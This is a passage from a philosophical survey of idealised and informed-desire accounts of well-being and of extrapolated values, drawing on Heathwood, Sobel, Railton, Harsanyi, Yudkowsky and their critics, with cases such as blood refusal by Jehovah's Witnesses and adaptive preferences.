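Heathwood accepts this and still sees no need for an idealised self. He distinguishes what is good in itself for a person from what is good for them *all things considered*, once all its effects are counted. Eating the pie is good in itself for the man but bad for him all things considered. On the theory Heathwood defends, satisfying an intrinsic desire adds an amount equal to the desire's strength, frustrating it subtracts the same amount, and the value of a life is the total. Suppose the man's craving has a strength of 5, and the allergic reaction would frustrate other desires, such as to avoid feeling sick and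 to go on a hike, with a combined strength of 30. If he eats the pie, the total is 5 − 30 = −25. If he goes without, it is −5. Heathwood can therefore say that the man should leave the pie alone while counting only desires the man actually has.

But is eating it good in itself? Heathwood tests a similar claim with a man who drinks from a polluted river. The test compares two stretches of his life that both end a few minutes after the choice, before any illness begins. In one he has drunk and is content, and in the other he is still thirsty. Most people will agree that the first is better. Another advantage of Heathwood's approach is that it doesn't require guessing what informed people would want. Many people know exactly what a food will do to them and still crave it.

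This works because the man's mistake later frustrates other things he wants, but some mistakes never do that. Suppose a woman treasures a violin because she believes it was her grandmother's. Years ago, a dealer secretly swapped her grandmother's violin for this one, and she will never find out. Keeping it frustrates nothing else that she wants. If she wants to keep this violin, she has what she wants, and nothing is wrong according to Heathwood's theory. Hubin could answer that she intrinsically wants her grandmother's violin, which she does not have. Sobel could say that her desire is not for this violin as it really is.

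Either answer seems better than telling her that all is well. But to find out which violin she wants, a helper would have to consider how she would feel if she learned about the exchange. Hubin may be right that her actual desires determine what is good for her. Even so, the helper needs to imagine what she would want if she knew more, if only as evidence of what she wants now.

### Refusing blood

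Jehovah's Witnesses, a Christian movement with more than nine million members, believe the Bible's command to "abstain from blood" applies to transfusions. For decades they refused blood even to save their lives. *Jehovah's Witnesses and autonomy* (Bock, 2012) cites an estimate that about a thousand of them died each year as a result.

The teaching has recently become less strict. Jehovah's Witnesses' *Each Witness Now Decides Whether to Accept or Donate Main Blood Components*, a statement of 18 September 2026, lets each member decide, by conscience, whether to accept red cells, white cells, plasma or platelets from another person. The ban on whole blood remains. Jamaica Gleaner's *Jehovah's Witnesses allow blood-derived products* (2026) counts this as the second revision of the year, and Bioethics Today's *The End of an Absolute* (2026) describes it as a move from a central ban towards individual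 autonomy. The hard case is now a Witness who needs blood to survive and refuses whole blood, or who also refuses red cells on grounds of conscience.

Julian Savulescu and Richard Momeyer argued that a refusal like hers is less autonomous than it looks. They think an autonomous choice must rest on rational beliefs, though the choice itself need not be rational, since people may knowingly choose what is worse for them. As Bock reports their argument, the Witnesses' beliefs about blood are irrational in two ways. They do not respond to evidence, because they depend on over-literal readings of the Bible that ignore its historical setting and other interpretations. They are also inconsistent, because Christians drink the "blood" of Jesus at communion, and because St Paul taught believers to live by faith and not as slaves to the law. Savulescu and Momeyer conclude that doctors should help such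 patients to think more rationally, as well as giving them medical information.

Bock replies that the Witnesses regard communion wine as only a symbol, and that Paul was warning Gentile converts against people who wanted them circumcised. In Acts, Paul himself passes on the instruction to abstain from blood. As for evidence, Bock argues that it can be reasonable to rely on an authority, as students rely on experts. Bock adds that if every patient had to test her beliefs against rival views, most patients without a religion would fail too. But Bock concedes that if Witnesses may not discuss their beliefs with outsiders, as one critic reports, there are serious doubts about the rationality of both members and leaders.

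These are good answers to the charge of inconsistency. On evidence, Bock mainly shows that almost no one could meet the standard. But neither side settles whether the refusal rests on a mistake, because a rational belief can be false. If a trusted friend hands a man a glass of bleach and tells him it is water, he has good reason to believe it, but he still needs someone to stop him from drinking it.

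Belief correction involves only working out what is true and what she would then choose. According to Bock, Witnesses believe that they will live for ever if they obey God's commands. For someone who believes this, eternity is worth far more than a few more decades on earth, so refusing blood is sensible. If the belief is false and she wants to go on living, the same values would lead her to choose the transfusion. This calculation has the same form as the one about the two drugs, but a doctor can show a patient the results of a drug trial and has nothing comparable to show a Witness. An atheist, a Catholic and a fellow Witness would each put different beliefs into the model and work out different wants for the same woman.

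Bock doubted that anything except evidence from God or the afterlife could change a Witness's mind. The 2026 announcement suggests that the Governing Body's word may be enough for many of them, because Witnesses regard it as appointed by Christ to interpret the Bible. A woman who refused red cells in August 2026 purely out of obedience could accept them in October without changing any of her values. According to the new statement, the Bible contains no comment on such decisions. By her own church's present reasoning, then, if she had died after refusing red cells in August, she would have died for a rule that is not in the Bible.

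Other wants may lie behind a refusal, and correcting the doctrine would not remove them all. *Are there morally relevant differences between hymen restoration and bloodless treatment*, which predates the change, explains that a member who accepted a transfusion could expect expulsion, after which other Witnesses, including friends and relatives, would shun her. A patient who had privately stopped believing might still refuse blood because she could not bear to lose her family, and she would be making no mistake. (The sources disagree about how likely this was. *Jehovah’s Witnesses and Their Compliance with Regulations on Smoking and Blood Treatment* dates the end of disciplinary action for accepting blood to 2000.)

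It also matters exactly what she is refusing. *Jehovah's Witnesses and Their Compliance* reports that Witnesses do not regard a transfusion given against a person's will as that person's sin. So her aim may be never to *accept* blood, rather than to avoid receiving it at any cost. In that case, a forced transfusion would save her life and leave her conscience clear, but it would not give her everything she wants if she also wants her refusal to count. No fact about blood or God shows that this want is a mistake. Working out what she wants also does not settle whether the doctor is permitted to override her.

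### Wants shaped by hardship

Hardship can change what people want without giving them any false beliefs. Philosophers call the resulting wants *adaptive preferences*. Jon Elster named his 1983 book on the subject, *Sour Grapes*, after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In the fable itself, the fox has a false belief, which tasting a sweet grape would correct. A fox who knew the grapes were sweet but had stopped wanting them would be a clearer example, and would be harder to help because he would have no false belief to correct.

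Martha Nussbaum has written about women who have had so little that they ask for no more, and she argues that governments should secure certain basic opportunities for everyone, whatever people currently prefer. Suppose a woman who has never been allowed to go to school says she does not want to learn to read. She may believe that women cannot learn, in which case a helper has a false belief to correct. But she may know that other women read and what they gain by it, and have stopped wanting to read because wanting it was painful. Correcting her beliefs will then not change her answer. To get a different answer, the helper would have to change her values, and would need some other justification for that.

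An objectionable cause is not enough to make a desire defective, so the origin of such preferences is not sufficient reason to discount them. Heathwood similarly argues that the man in the infomercial case is better off if the vacuum cleaner arrives and he is glad to have it, however manipulative the advertising was. Adapting to circumstances is also often sensible. If a runner loses the use of her legs and comes to care about chess, there is nothing wrong with her new interest, and a helper who kept trying to restore the old one would not be helping her.

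This reasoning is harder to accept when someone else caused the circumstances. If the woman's family kept her out of school, a helper who gives her only what she now asks for lets them set the limits of her wants. Lemaire (2020), in *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, agrees that her well-being should not depend only on satisfying such preferences. But he thinks it is a mistake to erase or replace them by asking what she would want under ideal conditions, and argues that a theory based on her actual attitudes can explain what is missing.

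A helper might start with the other things she wants. She may not want to read for its own sake but still want to understand her medicine, check what a shopkeeper charges her, or follow her daughter's schoolwork. Reading would help with all of these, and the helper can point this out without assuming anything about what an ideal version of her would care about. The helper could also open a free class nearby that is safe to attend. If her old preference came from having no choice, it may fade once she has one. If she still prefers to stay at home, the helper will have learned something about her that no calculation could have shown.

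## How an idealised preference is defined

Correcting a person's beliefs changes the person very little. Most philosophers who define an idealised preference go further and suppose that the person has also imagined things vividly, reflected for longer or calmed down, any of which can change what the person ends up wanting. Many of these philosophers have also hoped to explain what is good for a person. On a *full-information account*, a person's good is whatever they would want if they knew all the relevant facts.

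### Foresight, reflection and a calm mood

Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, begins with Thomas Hobbes's view that a man calls good whatever he desires. One objection is that people desire things they know are bad for them, such as champagne that will disagree with them, or revenge when they would do better to make peace. Sidgwick answers that the drinker foresees the after-effects but does not feel them in advance, so they don't weaken his desire enough. To learn what is good for him, we have to ask what he would desire if he could imagine the after-effects as vividly as the champagne.

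Foresight and a strong imagination may not be enough, because some ways of living change what people want. A man may sink into a life he never regrets and die a "contented pig", though he could have been more than that. Sidgwick therefore asks what the man would want *now* if he foresaw and imagined the results of every course open to him.

The word "now" in Sidgwick's definition can make a large difference. In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve imagines Paul, who has an artist's values but could become a banker and acquire a banker's values. On a scale from 0 for the worst life to 1 for the best, Paul rates life as a struggling artist at 0.8 and life as a successful banker at 0.3. If he became that banker, he would rate the same life at 1. Sidgwick's definition uses Paul's present rating of 0.3. This keeps the definition from favouring life as a contented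 pig, but it also judges Paul's life as a banker by values he would no longer hold.

Sidgwick points out that his definition contains only facts, some hypothetical, and no judgement about what anyone ought to want. He thought it intelligible but preferred another, on which a man's good is what he would desire if his desires were in harmony with reason and he had only himself to consider. Sidgwick held that a rational person cares equally about every part of his life. If someone has vividly imagined his old age and still cares more about this weekend, his preference fits the first definition but not the second.

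In 1971 John Rawls, whom crazy88 and a co-author quote, defined a person's good by a plan rather than by separate wishes. It is the plan she would choose if she knew all the relevant facts and had reflected carefully on what it would be like to carry out each plan open to her. A wish to be a concert pianist and a wish for six children might both survive full information if she considers them one at a time, but a plan has to fit into one life, so she has to consider them together.

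In 1979, Richard Brandt proposed a process called *cognitive psychotherapy*, in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments, without being told what to value. Rational desires are those that survive the process. According to *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, it works mainly on childhood associations, which form when two things happen to occur together or when a child extends a reaction from one thing to others like it. The economist Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, gives an example of the second kind. A man has good reason to resent a bad teacher, but many years later he also resents a stranger whose accent reminds him of that teacher. He need not have any false belief, since he knows she is someone else. Telling him so once would achieve nothing, but the resentment might fade if he reminded himself of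 it whenever they met.

Brandt asks only whether a desire survives, so it does not matter what the desire is for. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* objects that this test separates healthy desires from unhealthy ones, which is not the same as separating rational desires from irrational ones. The man with the grudge will probably be glad to lose it, whether it is called unhealthy or irrational. But a woman who loves the smell of incense only because her grandmother used to take her to church also has a childhood association, and she may not want to be cured of it.

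In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, Harsanyi (1977) distinguishes people's *manifest* preferences, which show in their behaviour, from their *true* preferences, which they would have if they had all the relevant facts, always reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. The last condition covers someone who knows the facts and can reason well but is too angry to do so. Harsanyi wanted to combine this definition with a principle he called preference autonomy, that what is good for a person ultimately depends only on that person's own wants. On this principle, saying that someone wants something bad for them can only mean that it conflicts with what they want at some deeper level.

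Some "true" preferences are ones the person already has, and others are ones the person would acquire. Ron, a patient in Harsanyi's later paper, has pneumonia and asks for medicine B, which will not work, when medicine A would cure him. The word "true" fits his case well because, underneath, he wants to get well. It fits Sobel's pineapple example less well, because Sobel has no desire for pineapple at any level until he tries it. Harsanyi's main term in the later paper is *informed* preferences, which he calls theoretical constructs that nobody can observe directly.

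Harsanyi takes the autonomy principle seriously even for drug addicts. If an addict decides after careful thought that he would be better off without the drug, that is his informed preference, even if he gives in the next time he feels the urge. If he decides with equal care that he would be better off continuing, we have to accept that too. Most dying patients in severe pain want to keep taking their painkillers, but Freud refused strong ones in his last illness because he would rather suffer than be unable to think clearly. Harsanyi's one exception is what he calls spurious preferences, which he refuses to count, such as a neurotic's wish to wash his hands yet again, or a taste that people have talked themselves into because it is fashionable. Information will not always remove these preferences, since the neurotic may already know that his hands are clean.

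Voorhoeve reports Richard Arneson's 1990 definition, in which an idealised preference is one a person would have after deliberating for as long as would be ideal, with full information, in a calm mood, thinking clearly and making no errors. Arneson counts only the preferences she would have on her own behalf. Sidgwick similarly set aside whatever a person wants out of benevolence. Without some such restriction, a woman who gives her friend the last slice of pizza would count as doing what is best for herself.

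### Asking the informed self for advice

Asking what an improved version of a person wants raises a problem, however much the definition adds to that person. crazy88 and a co-author describe someone who wants to see a film and would benefit from looking up the session times. A fully informed version of him wouldn't want to look them up, because he would already know them. If his good were whatever his informed self wanted, looking up the times would do him no good, and he might miss the film. This is the conditional fallacy again, because the informed film-goer, like the squash player who has learned to keep his temper, has different needs from the man he is supposed to help.

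Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, imagines turning an ordinary man, A, into A+ by giving him unlimited powers of thought and imagination, together with complete knowledge of his own body, mind, history and surroundings. We then ask A+ what he would want himself to want, or more generally to pursue, if he were back in A's position, rather than what he wants now. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) describes this wording as designed to avoid the fallacy. Railton observes that A+ presumably has no desire for more information, since he already has it all, but might well want to want it if he had to be A again. For the same reason, the informed film-goer can tell the actual one to check the times. Philosophers call someone in A+'s position an *ideal advisor*, meaning a better-informed version of a person whom we ask what the actual person should want or do.

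Railton's example is Lonnie, who is travelling abroad and feels miserable. He is homesick, his stomach is upset, and he craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus, his idealised counterpart, can see that Lonnie is also dehydrated, which travellers often cannot tell from how they feel. Milk is hard to digest and would make both his stomach and the dehydration worse, whereas plenty of clear fluids would soon help, even with the homesickness. Lonnie-Plus also knows how unpleasant Lonnie will find the fluids. Given all this, Lonnie-Plus would want to drink clear fluids if he were in Lonnie's place.

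If Lonnie-Plus has the same dehydrated body as Lonnie, he presumably wants clear fluids for himself too, so the example doesn't require us to ask separately what he would want for Lonnie. That question matters if a pharmacist next door could tell Lonnie what is wrong with him. Lonnie-Plus has nothing to learn from the pharmacist, so he has no reason to visit, but he would certainly want Lonnie to go.

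Railton thinks clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, his tastes and the drinks available, not because Lonnie-Plus recommends them. Lonnie-Plus recommends them because he knows those facts. Railton compares this to radioactive decay. If there is one chance in five that a sample of uranium will decay at a certain rate, an ideally informed physicist will put the probability at one fifth, and the chance explains that judgement rather than the other way round.

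The facts can also explain what happens to people. Tad, another traveller in the same condition, wants clear fluids, drinks them and feels better, while Lonnie remains listless. Whether Tad knew the treatment or was lucky, his wants matched his interests better than Lonnie's did. On this view, a doctor who finds that Lonnie is dehydrated can treat him without consulting an imaginary adviser. The adviser is more useful when the facts are known but somebody still has to weigh them as Lonnie would, for instance if he must choose between going home early and finishing the trip.

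Even with the new question, A+ may be psychologically unable to set aside his current desires when he imagines being A again. Railton calls this a measurement problem and thinks it is to be expected, because even ordinary questions about what people prefer tend to change their answers. He advises caution about any claim that ignores this effect.

### Described by perfections or reached by a process

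There are two ways to specify an improved version of a person. One is to list its perfections, such as knowing every consequence of its beliefs and thinking infinitely fast. crazy88 and a co-author call this an *idealised* agent. The other is to start from the actual person and describe the changes or experiences they go through, which gives an *extrapolated* agent. Extrapolation is working out what a person would want by following such a process. The resulting agent need not be perfect in any respect.

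LessWrong's entry on extrapolated volition gives a small example. A friend asks you to bring her orange juice from the refrigerator. There is none, so you bring lemonade, because you imagine she would ask for it if she knew what was there. You have added one fact to your model of her and changed nothing else. Other idealisations change more. Someone who wants revenge on the Capulets might give up the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. A man who campaigns against green shoes, believing he does so out of kindness, might stop if he could read a printout of his emotions and see how much bitterness was there.

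Brandt's repeated exposure to facts is an extrapolation. Railton's A+ looks like an idealised agent, since Railton describes him by what he knows and how well he thinks. But Railton wonders in a note whether this description is definite enough to determine what A+ would want, and suggests working it out in steps. We can often say how someone's desires would change if he learned one more thing. Lonnie, for example, would no longer want to act on his craving if he knew what milk would do to him. A large change in belief is a series of small ones, so we might follow the series all the way to A+. Railton admits that this works only if the order of the steps does not affect the final result, which he calls a big "if".

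The order in which a person learns things quite likely matters sometimes. Suppose one person tours a slaughterhouse and then spends a year with a family of pig farmers, while another does the same things in reverse. Both end up knowing the same facts, but they may well have different sympathies. Anyone who extrapolates a preference therefore has to choose an order and defend it, a problem that people can overlook if they define an idealised preference by its perfections alone.

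The *ideal observer* that Roderick Firth described in 1952 is different from both kinds of agent, though the names are easy to confuse. According to an entry on the website of the Swiss university EPFL, Firth required the observer to know all the non-moral facts, be able to perceive or imagine everything, have no interests at stake, be free of passion, be consistent, and be otherwise normal. Firth left out moral facts because he wanted to explain moral judgements by the observer's reactions, and building those judgements into the observer would make the explanation circular.

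An ideal advisor is a version of a particular person and advises on that person's life. If Lonnie and Tad had only one bottle of water between them, Lonnie-Plus might want Lonnie to have it and Tad-Plus might want Tad to have it, and neither would be mistaken. Firth's observer is impartial and might want them to share. Harsanyi uses both kinds of figure. He defines what is good for each person by that person's true preferences, and uses an impartial spectator, borrowed from Adam Smith, to combine those preferences.

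### What the word "right" refers to

Yudkowsky uses extrapolation more ambitiously in his 2008 essay *The Meaning of Right*. He asks what people mean when they call an act right, regardless of who benefits. This is a question in metaethics, which studies what kind of property goodness is rather than which things are good. He answers that "right" refers to the result of extrapolating one's present values.

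LessWrong lists Harsanyi's and Railton's theories among the closest to Yudkowsky's, but Railton defines only what is good *for* somebody. He accepts that some people's natures might make rather unpleasant things part of their good, and he would condemn a cruel desire as morally bad. Yudkowsky is trying to explain what it means to call such a desire morally bad.

Yudkowsky explains rightness by comparing it to a simpler property. If your brain automatically divided the number of objects in any group by five and showed you the remainder, a group of 17 would look like a group of 2. You might wrongly think that this "remainder-ness" was attached to the objects like an electric charge, but it would still be true that 17 objects leave a remainder of 2. Yudkowsky thinks that rightness is similar, except that the calculation is enormous. It covers whether everyone survived, whether people are happy,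 whether they control their own lives, and much more, including the arguments that would change your mind if you heard them. Nobody can write it down, and we use it without knowing most of what is in it.

On this theory, people can be wrong about morality, as they can about a long sum, because their present opinions only approximate what they would think after hearing all the arguments. In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Yudkowsky regrets using the word "computation", which did not convey this to his readers, and suggests "idealized abstract dynamic" instead.

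Now imagine that somebody slips you a pill that makes you want to kill people. If "right" meant whatever one's values at the time would lead to, killing would become right as soon as the pill took effect. Yudkowsky denies this. Write V₀ for your present values, V₁ for the values the pill would give you, and E(V) for the result of extrapolating a set of values V. There are two ways to read the word:

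- "Right" takes in whatever values the person has in the situation we are imagining. Before the pill it refers to E(V₀) and afterwards to E(V₁), which may well approve of killing.
- "Right", as you use it today, refers to E(V₀) and nothing else, even when you are talking about a world in which you have taken the pill.

Yudkowsky takes the second reading. The pill would change what you do, because something other than rightness would then guide you, but it would not change what is right. Similarly, a pill that made 17 objects look as if they left a remainder of 3 would not change the actual remainder. By the same reasoning, a helper that can alter people cannot make an action right by making them want it afterwards.

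Arguments change people's values, as the pill does, so the definition needs a reason to allow arguments and exclude the pill. According to LessWrong, E includes the person's own standards for telling a valid argument from something that merely changes minds. A rotating pattern of spirals might hack a human brain into new opinions, but few people would accept that as a way of learning what is right. A person's present values are therefore both the starting point of the extrapolation and the standard for which influences may change those values along the way.

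The theory has more trouble with disagreement. If a man already has the values V₁ and says that killing is right, he is talking about E(V₁), and what he says may be true in his sense of the word, so you and he are not contradicting each other. Yudkowsky accepts this for a machine whose only goal is making paperclips, which no moral argument would persuade. For human beings, he hopes that a shared psychology makes their extrapolated values overlap, so that people who argue about what is right are mostly arguing about the same thing. But if two people are opposed over abortion and no further fact or argument would change either's mind, they certainly seem to disagree. The theory implies that they have been talking about different things if their extrapolated values differ.

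*By Which It May Be Judged* discusses a similar case, in which someone thinks of Euclidean geometry on hearing the word "numbers". This person has attached the word to a different object and has not said anything false. It is much harder to believe that two neighbours who have argued over abortion for thirty years, and understand each other's position very well, are also attaching the same word to different objects.

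Another objection goes back to the philosopher G. E. Moore, who argued in 1903 that no definition of "good" can succeed, because one can always sensibly ask whether the thing it describes is good. If "good" just meant the output of extrapolation, asking whether that output is good would be trivial. The question does not seem trivial, so the two cannot mean the same thing.

Yudkowsky replies on LessWrong that two things can be identical without being obviously so, and that people may need to think for a long time and consider many arguments before they see it. For example, someone can sensibly ask whether 7 × 11 × 13 is 1,001, even though the answer could not have been otherwise. He adds that anyone who asks whether the big function is right must judge it by their own sense of rightness, and that this sense *is* the big function. If we could write out the function and the sense of rightness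 in full, the two would be identical.

This shows that the theory could be true even though Moore's question feels open, but not that it is true. Nobody can write out the function to check the theory, as we can check a multiplication by doing it. The case for the theory therefore has to rest on what it explains, such as our refusal to say that the pill would make killing right.

Yudkowsky does not expect extrapolation to settle moral arguments unless somebody builds a machine that can carry it out. According to LessWrong, if a sufficiently intelligent and trustworthy machine told you that you would no longer want to eat cows after thinking about it for a while, you would have learned something about whether it is right to eat them.

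## Objections to using an idealised self as the standard

Philosophers idealise the self to give people a standard they can fall short of. If whatever people approve of were automatically right for them, they could never be mistaken about it, and *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) objects that this would make reflection superfluous.

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) lists several kinds of mistake that an idealised self might correct. Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a simple robot that feels nothing. Denny is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano. He knows that giving the money to a malaria charity would probably save several lives, and he would give it if he pictured those lives more vividly. Harriet wants a co-worker to suffer and wishes she didn't. Of the three, only Alfred has a fact wrong. Carlsmith wonders whether idealising appeals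 to people because they are thinking of cases like Alfred's, when most of the difficulty is in cases like Denny's and Harriet's.

### Too many informed selves

Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the full-information account is unworkable. crazy88 and Luke Muehlhauser take four objections from Sobel's paper and ask whether they also count against coherent extrapolated volition applied to a single person.

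The first objection is that people's outlooks change over time, and so would the outlooks of their informed selves. Suppose a woman of 25 can take a job abroad or stay near her parents. Her fully informed self at 25 and her fully informed self at 60 would know the same facts but give her opposite advice. The younger self would rate the job at 8 and staying at 4, while the older self would rate the job at 3 and staying at 6.

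Any choice of a single age to listen to looks arbitrary, though Sidgwick's definition chooses the present, which is at least the age at which she has to decide. The two women might agree if they knew enough, but that needs an argument and seems unlikely. Adding up the ratings gives 11 for the job and 10 for staying, but the older woman may use numbers more sparingly, so that each of her points stands for twice as much. Then the job gets 14 and staying gets 16. Knowing everything about jobs and parents does not tell either woman how to convert one scale into the other. The same problem arises in comparing the welfare of two different people.

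Muehlhauser and crazy88 favour a parliament in reply, an idea they take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A computer would simulate many versions of one person, extrapolated from different ages and along different paths of development. Some of these versions would then vote and make trades in a parliament. The woman's 25-year-old version might give up the job in return for a year of travel, if her 60-year-old version did not much mind the travel.

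This procedure is definite and avoids picking a single age, but someone still has to decide how many seats each age gets, and a simple vote ignores how strongly the members feel. Setting the parliament's rules therefore raises the problem of converting scales again. crazy88 and Muehlhauser accept that the parliament may not adequately define what is good for someone, but they offer it as a way of finding out. They say they would consider themselves better informed about their own values if they knew how their parliaments had voted. Yudkowsky, commenting on their essay, similarly finds the procedure appealing because a machine might actually be able to carry it out.

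Treating the parliament's vote only as evidence of what is good for the woman makes the parliament easier to defend, since evidence can be useful without always being right. But we still need an account of what is good for her.

### Living every life

Sobel's next two objections concern how an informed self could become informed. He thinks that some lives can be judged only by someone who has lived them, and that living one life can make a person unable to experience another without bias. His later paper uses the example of a first kiss. To know what each of your possible first kisses would be like, you would have to experience many of them, but after the first you would no longer be someone who had never kissed anyone.

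Sobel thinks the most plausible way around this problem is amnesia. The informed self lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and so on. At the end it gets all its memories back and compares the lives.

His second objection is that remembering a life may be very different from living it. Someone who has been both a monk and a gambler may look back on the monk's hours of prayer with a gambler's boredom. But the monk did not find them boring, and the informed self is supposed to be judging the monk's experience.

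The best reply is probably to deny that a life must be lived to be judged. Nobody has to try a life of constant toothache to know that the same life without it would be better. This works for easy comparisons, but a definition of a person's good has to cover the hard ones too. One option is to hold that neither life is better when informed judges cannot decide between them. That seems tolerable for the monk and the gambler, but it won't help someone who is deciding whether to enter a monastery. Despite his own objections, Sobel still thought in 2009 that informed desires offered the most plausible account of well-being available.

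The third objection is that remembering thousands of forgotten lives at once might drive the informed self mad. Requiring it to stay sane may not help, because perhaps anyone similar enough to the original person to speak for them would go mad, leaving nobody to consult. Railton's A+ might cope, since Railton gives him unlimited powers of imagination, but adding to A+'s mind makes him less like A, the original person.

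A parliament needs no amnesia, because each member has lived only one life. But this also means that no member can compare its life with all the others, so each may overrate or underrate what it knows. crazy88 and Muehlhauser think this might rule out using the parliament as a definition, but not as a source of advice, provided the members together know enough to produce a good result. They also see a danger in choosing members at random. If most of the lives a person could lead would drive them insane, most members of the parliament would be insane. And if the simulations have to be very accurate, the members may themselves be people with moral claims. A helper who simulated a thousand versions of the woman to find out whether she should take the job might then have obligations to all of them.

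Sobel's fourth objection is that an informed self might think the ordinary person so limited that they would be better off dead. Sobel accepts that death is sometimes good for someone, but he worries that the informed self would reach this judgement because of the contrast with its own condition. Similarly, we might think we would be better off dead after an accident that caused us severe mental damage, even if life afterwards would be quite pleasant.

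Railton's wording helps here, because he asks what A+ would want if he were going to be A again, with A's mind and no memory of having been anything better. A would not miss that better state because he would not know about it, and an adviser who fully grasps this has less reason to find A's life unbearable. Still, A+ might understand that A is content but not think such contentment is worth much, and no fact would show that he was wrong. crazy88 and Muehlhauser do not claim that a parliament solves this problem. It could include members who had been improved only slightly and were fond of ordinary life, but whoever gave them enough seats to win would already have decided that ordinary life was worth living.

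### Advice from a stranger

Even if a sane and fully informed version of a person is possible, the person may not care what that version wants. Connie Rosati raised this objection in 1995. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her paper, she thinks that what is good for someone must connect with what that person cares about. For example, a man may freely tell his friends their faults. To understand how this feels to them, his informed self must be able to sympathise with them, and will then probably want him to be gentler. But the man himself may have no such sympathy. He may feel that he doesn't have to be gentler, just as someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of himself wants one.

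The comparison with chocolate is not quite fair to Railton's theory. An adviser who loved chocolate would know that the actual man hates it, and would recommend something else. The case of the blunt man is harder to answer, because he and his adviser disagree about whether his friends' feelings matter. Norlin says it is an empirical question whether people would care about their informed selves' wishes, but does not pursue it.

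Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, sees a further difficulty in asking a person's informed self what it wants for their actual self. If John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, that tells us about John's goals, not about what is good for the neighbour. If my informed self wanted a life of leisure for himself and a life of hard work for me, we should conclude that he perversely wanted me to suffer. We trust his advice because we assume that he wishes me well. But wishing me well means wanting what is good for me, which is what the theory was supposed to explain, so a theory that requires the adviser to be benevolent is circular.

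Railton can answer the part of this objection that concerns malice. If the adviser has to imagine living my life himself, he would be doing the hard work, and he has the same reason to avoid it that I have. But this doesn't deal with an adviser who has come to value something strange. Shemmer imagines an informed self who undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but do not require, and who now wants the ordinary man to convert as well. Converting is unreasonable from the ordinary man's point of view, even if he hears that his informed self recommends it. Shemmer suggests requiring that somebody the man has good reason to trust could, at least in principle, see why the man should take the advice. But he thinks the resulting theory no longer matches what people ordinarily mean by a good life.

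Rosati was not sure how far to press her own objection. Shemmer reports that she first suggests a person may say her informed self is "not really her", then allows that this may not matter. An informed self could still have authority if it addressed the concerns that made the person want a wider view. Harriet wishes she did not enjoy her co-worker's failures, so she might welcome advice from someone who had stopped enjoying them. The blunt man has no such wish, so this reply may not give his informed self any authority over him.

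An informed self becomes stranger the more it has to know. Carlsmith thinks writers treat "full information" as a modest improvement, when it would take something closer to a god. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows him an ideal world in which patterns of light bounce between tiny mirror-like machines. Galaxy Joe explains that this is a bit like happiness, or perhaps like abstract jazz, but probably not conscious. Carlsmith would rather make a world of happy puppies, which galaxy Joe says would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can fully accept that he would agree if he went through the process that produced galaxy Joe, and still wonder whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or gone wrong.

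Rosati's other objection is that a fully informed adviser may be impossible. Choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream doesn't change a person's tastes, but choosing between a life of close attention to other people and a life of determined insensitivity means choosing which feelings to develop, and only someone with the right feelings can fully appreciate either life. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change character to suit each, and might have no settled character from which to prefer one to the other. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that trying to imagine such an adviser leads to difficulties, not that one is impossible. Shemmer thinks the argument, which he attributes to both Rosati and Sobel, succeeds against the usual form of the theory.

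Norlin suggests avoiding this problem by requiring only that a person know everything *they* are capable of knowing. Rosati herself speaks of a person who is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. An adviser like this would be recognisable and could probably exist. But if the blunt man is incapable of sympathy, his adviser will lack it too, and will see nothing to regret in a life without it. Anyone who feels that the man is missing something must say that his good depends on more than what he could come to want.

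### Why improve a desire at all?

These objections are about whether the ideal self exists and whether anyone should listen to it. David Enoch asked in 2005 why a subjectivist should want one. A subjectivist, in this debate, is someone who holds that a person's desires *make* things good for that person and do not merely detect what is good already. As Sobel summarises it, Enoch's challenge runs roughly as follows:

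1. We have good reason to put a fresh battery in a watch, because we want it to show the right time, and the right time does not depend on the watch.
2. If the reading on the watch *made* it that time, a fresh battery could not make the watch more accurate. Whatever it showed would be right.
3. Subjectivists say that desires are like this second watch.
4. So they cannot defend improving people's desires in the way that we defend improving an ordinary watch.
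5. Unless they have some other reason, they are improving desires only to get answers that they already find plausible.

Enoch considers several other reasons for idealising. One is that it gives better results, since it avoids saying that drinking bleach is good for a man who wants to. He replies that many different theories could give the right results, so a theory needs something more in its favour. Another is that people trust their desires more when they have imagined an option fully. Enoch explains this by saying that people assume, rightly or wrongly, that some things are good independently of what they want, and that careful imagination helps to reveal them. He allows that subjectivists are in a better position if they admit that they are revising how people ordinarily think about value. Sobel points out that many of the best-known defenders of idealised preferences intended such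 a revision, which makes the challenge much less sweeping than it first appears.

Sobel's main reply is that the idealisation has an independent fact to track, which is what the option would really be like and not a fact about value. The woman who wants to marry her high school sweetheart has a false picture of the marriage, and giving her a true one would show whether she wants the marriage itself. He also doubts that anyone rigged the theory to get answers they already liked. Critics constantly complain that nobody can know what a fully informed person would want, so someone who wanted particular answers would have chosen a less obscure standard.

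Enoch thinks that actual desires are the natural starting point for a subjectivist, because a person's good should not be alien to them. But the desires people would have if they knew more often don't feel alien to them. A parent who says "try it, you might like it" is appealing to the child's own tastes, and visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat without feeling threatened by the desires they will form as a result. Some actual desires, such as Harriet's, do feel alien to the person who has them.

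Dale Dorsey also holds that the central idea of subjectivism calls for idealised attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists suppose. He thinks both critics and defenders have overlooked how many different purposes idealisation can serve in a theory. Correcting a false belief about a marriage, calming an angry man and reconciling two conflicting wishes are different kinds of idealisation, and a good reason for one may not be a reason for the others.

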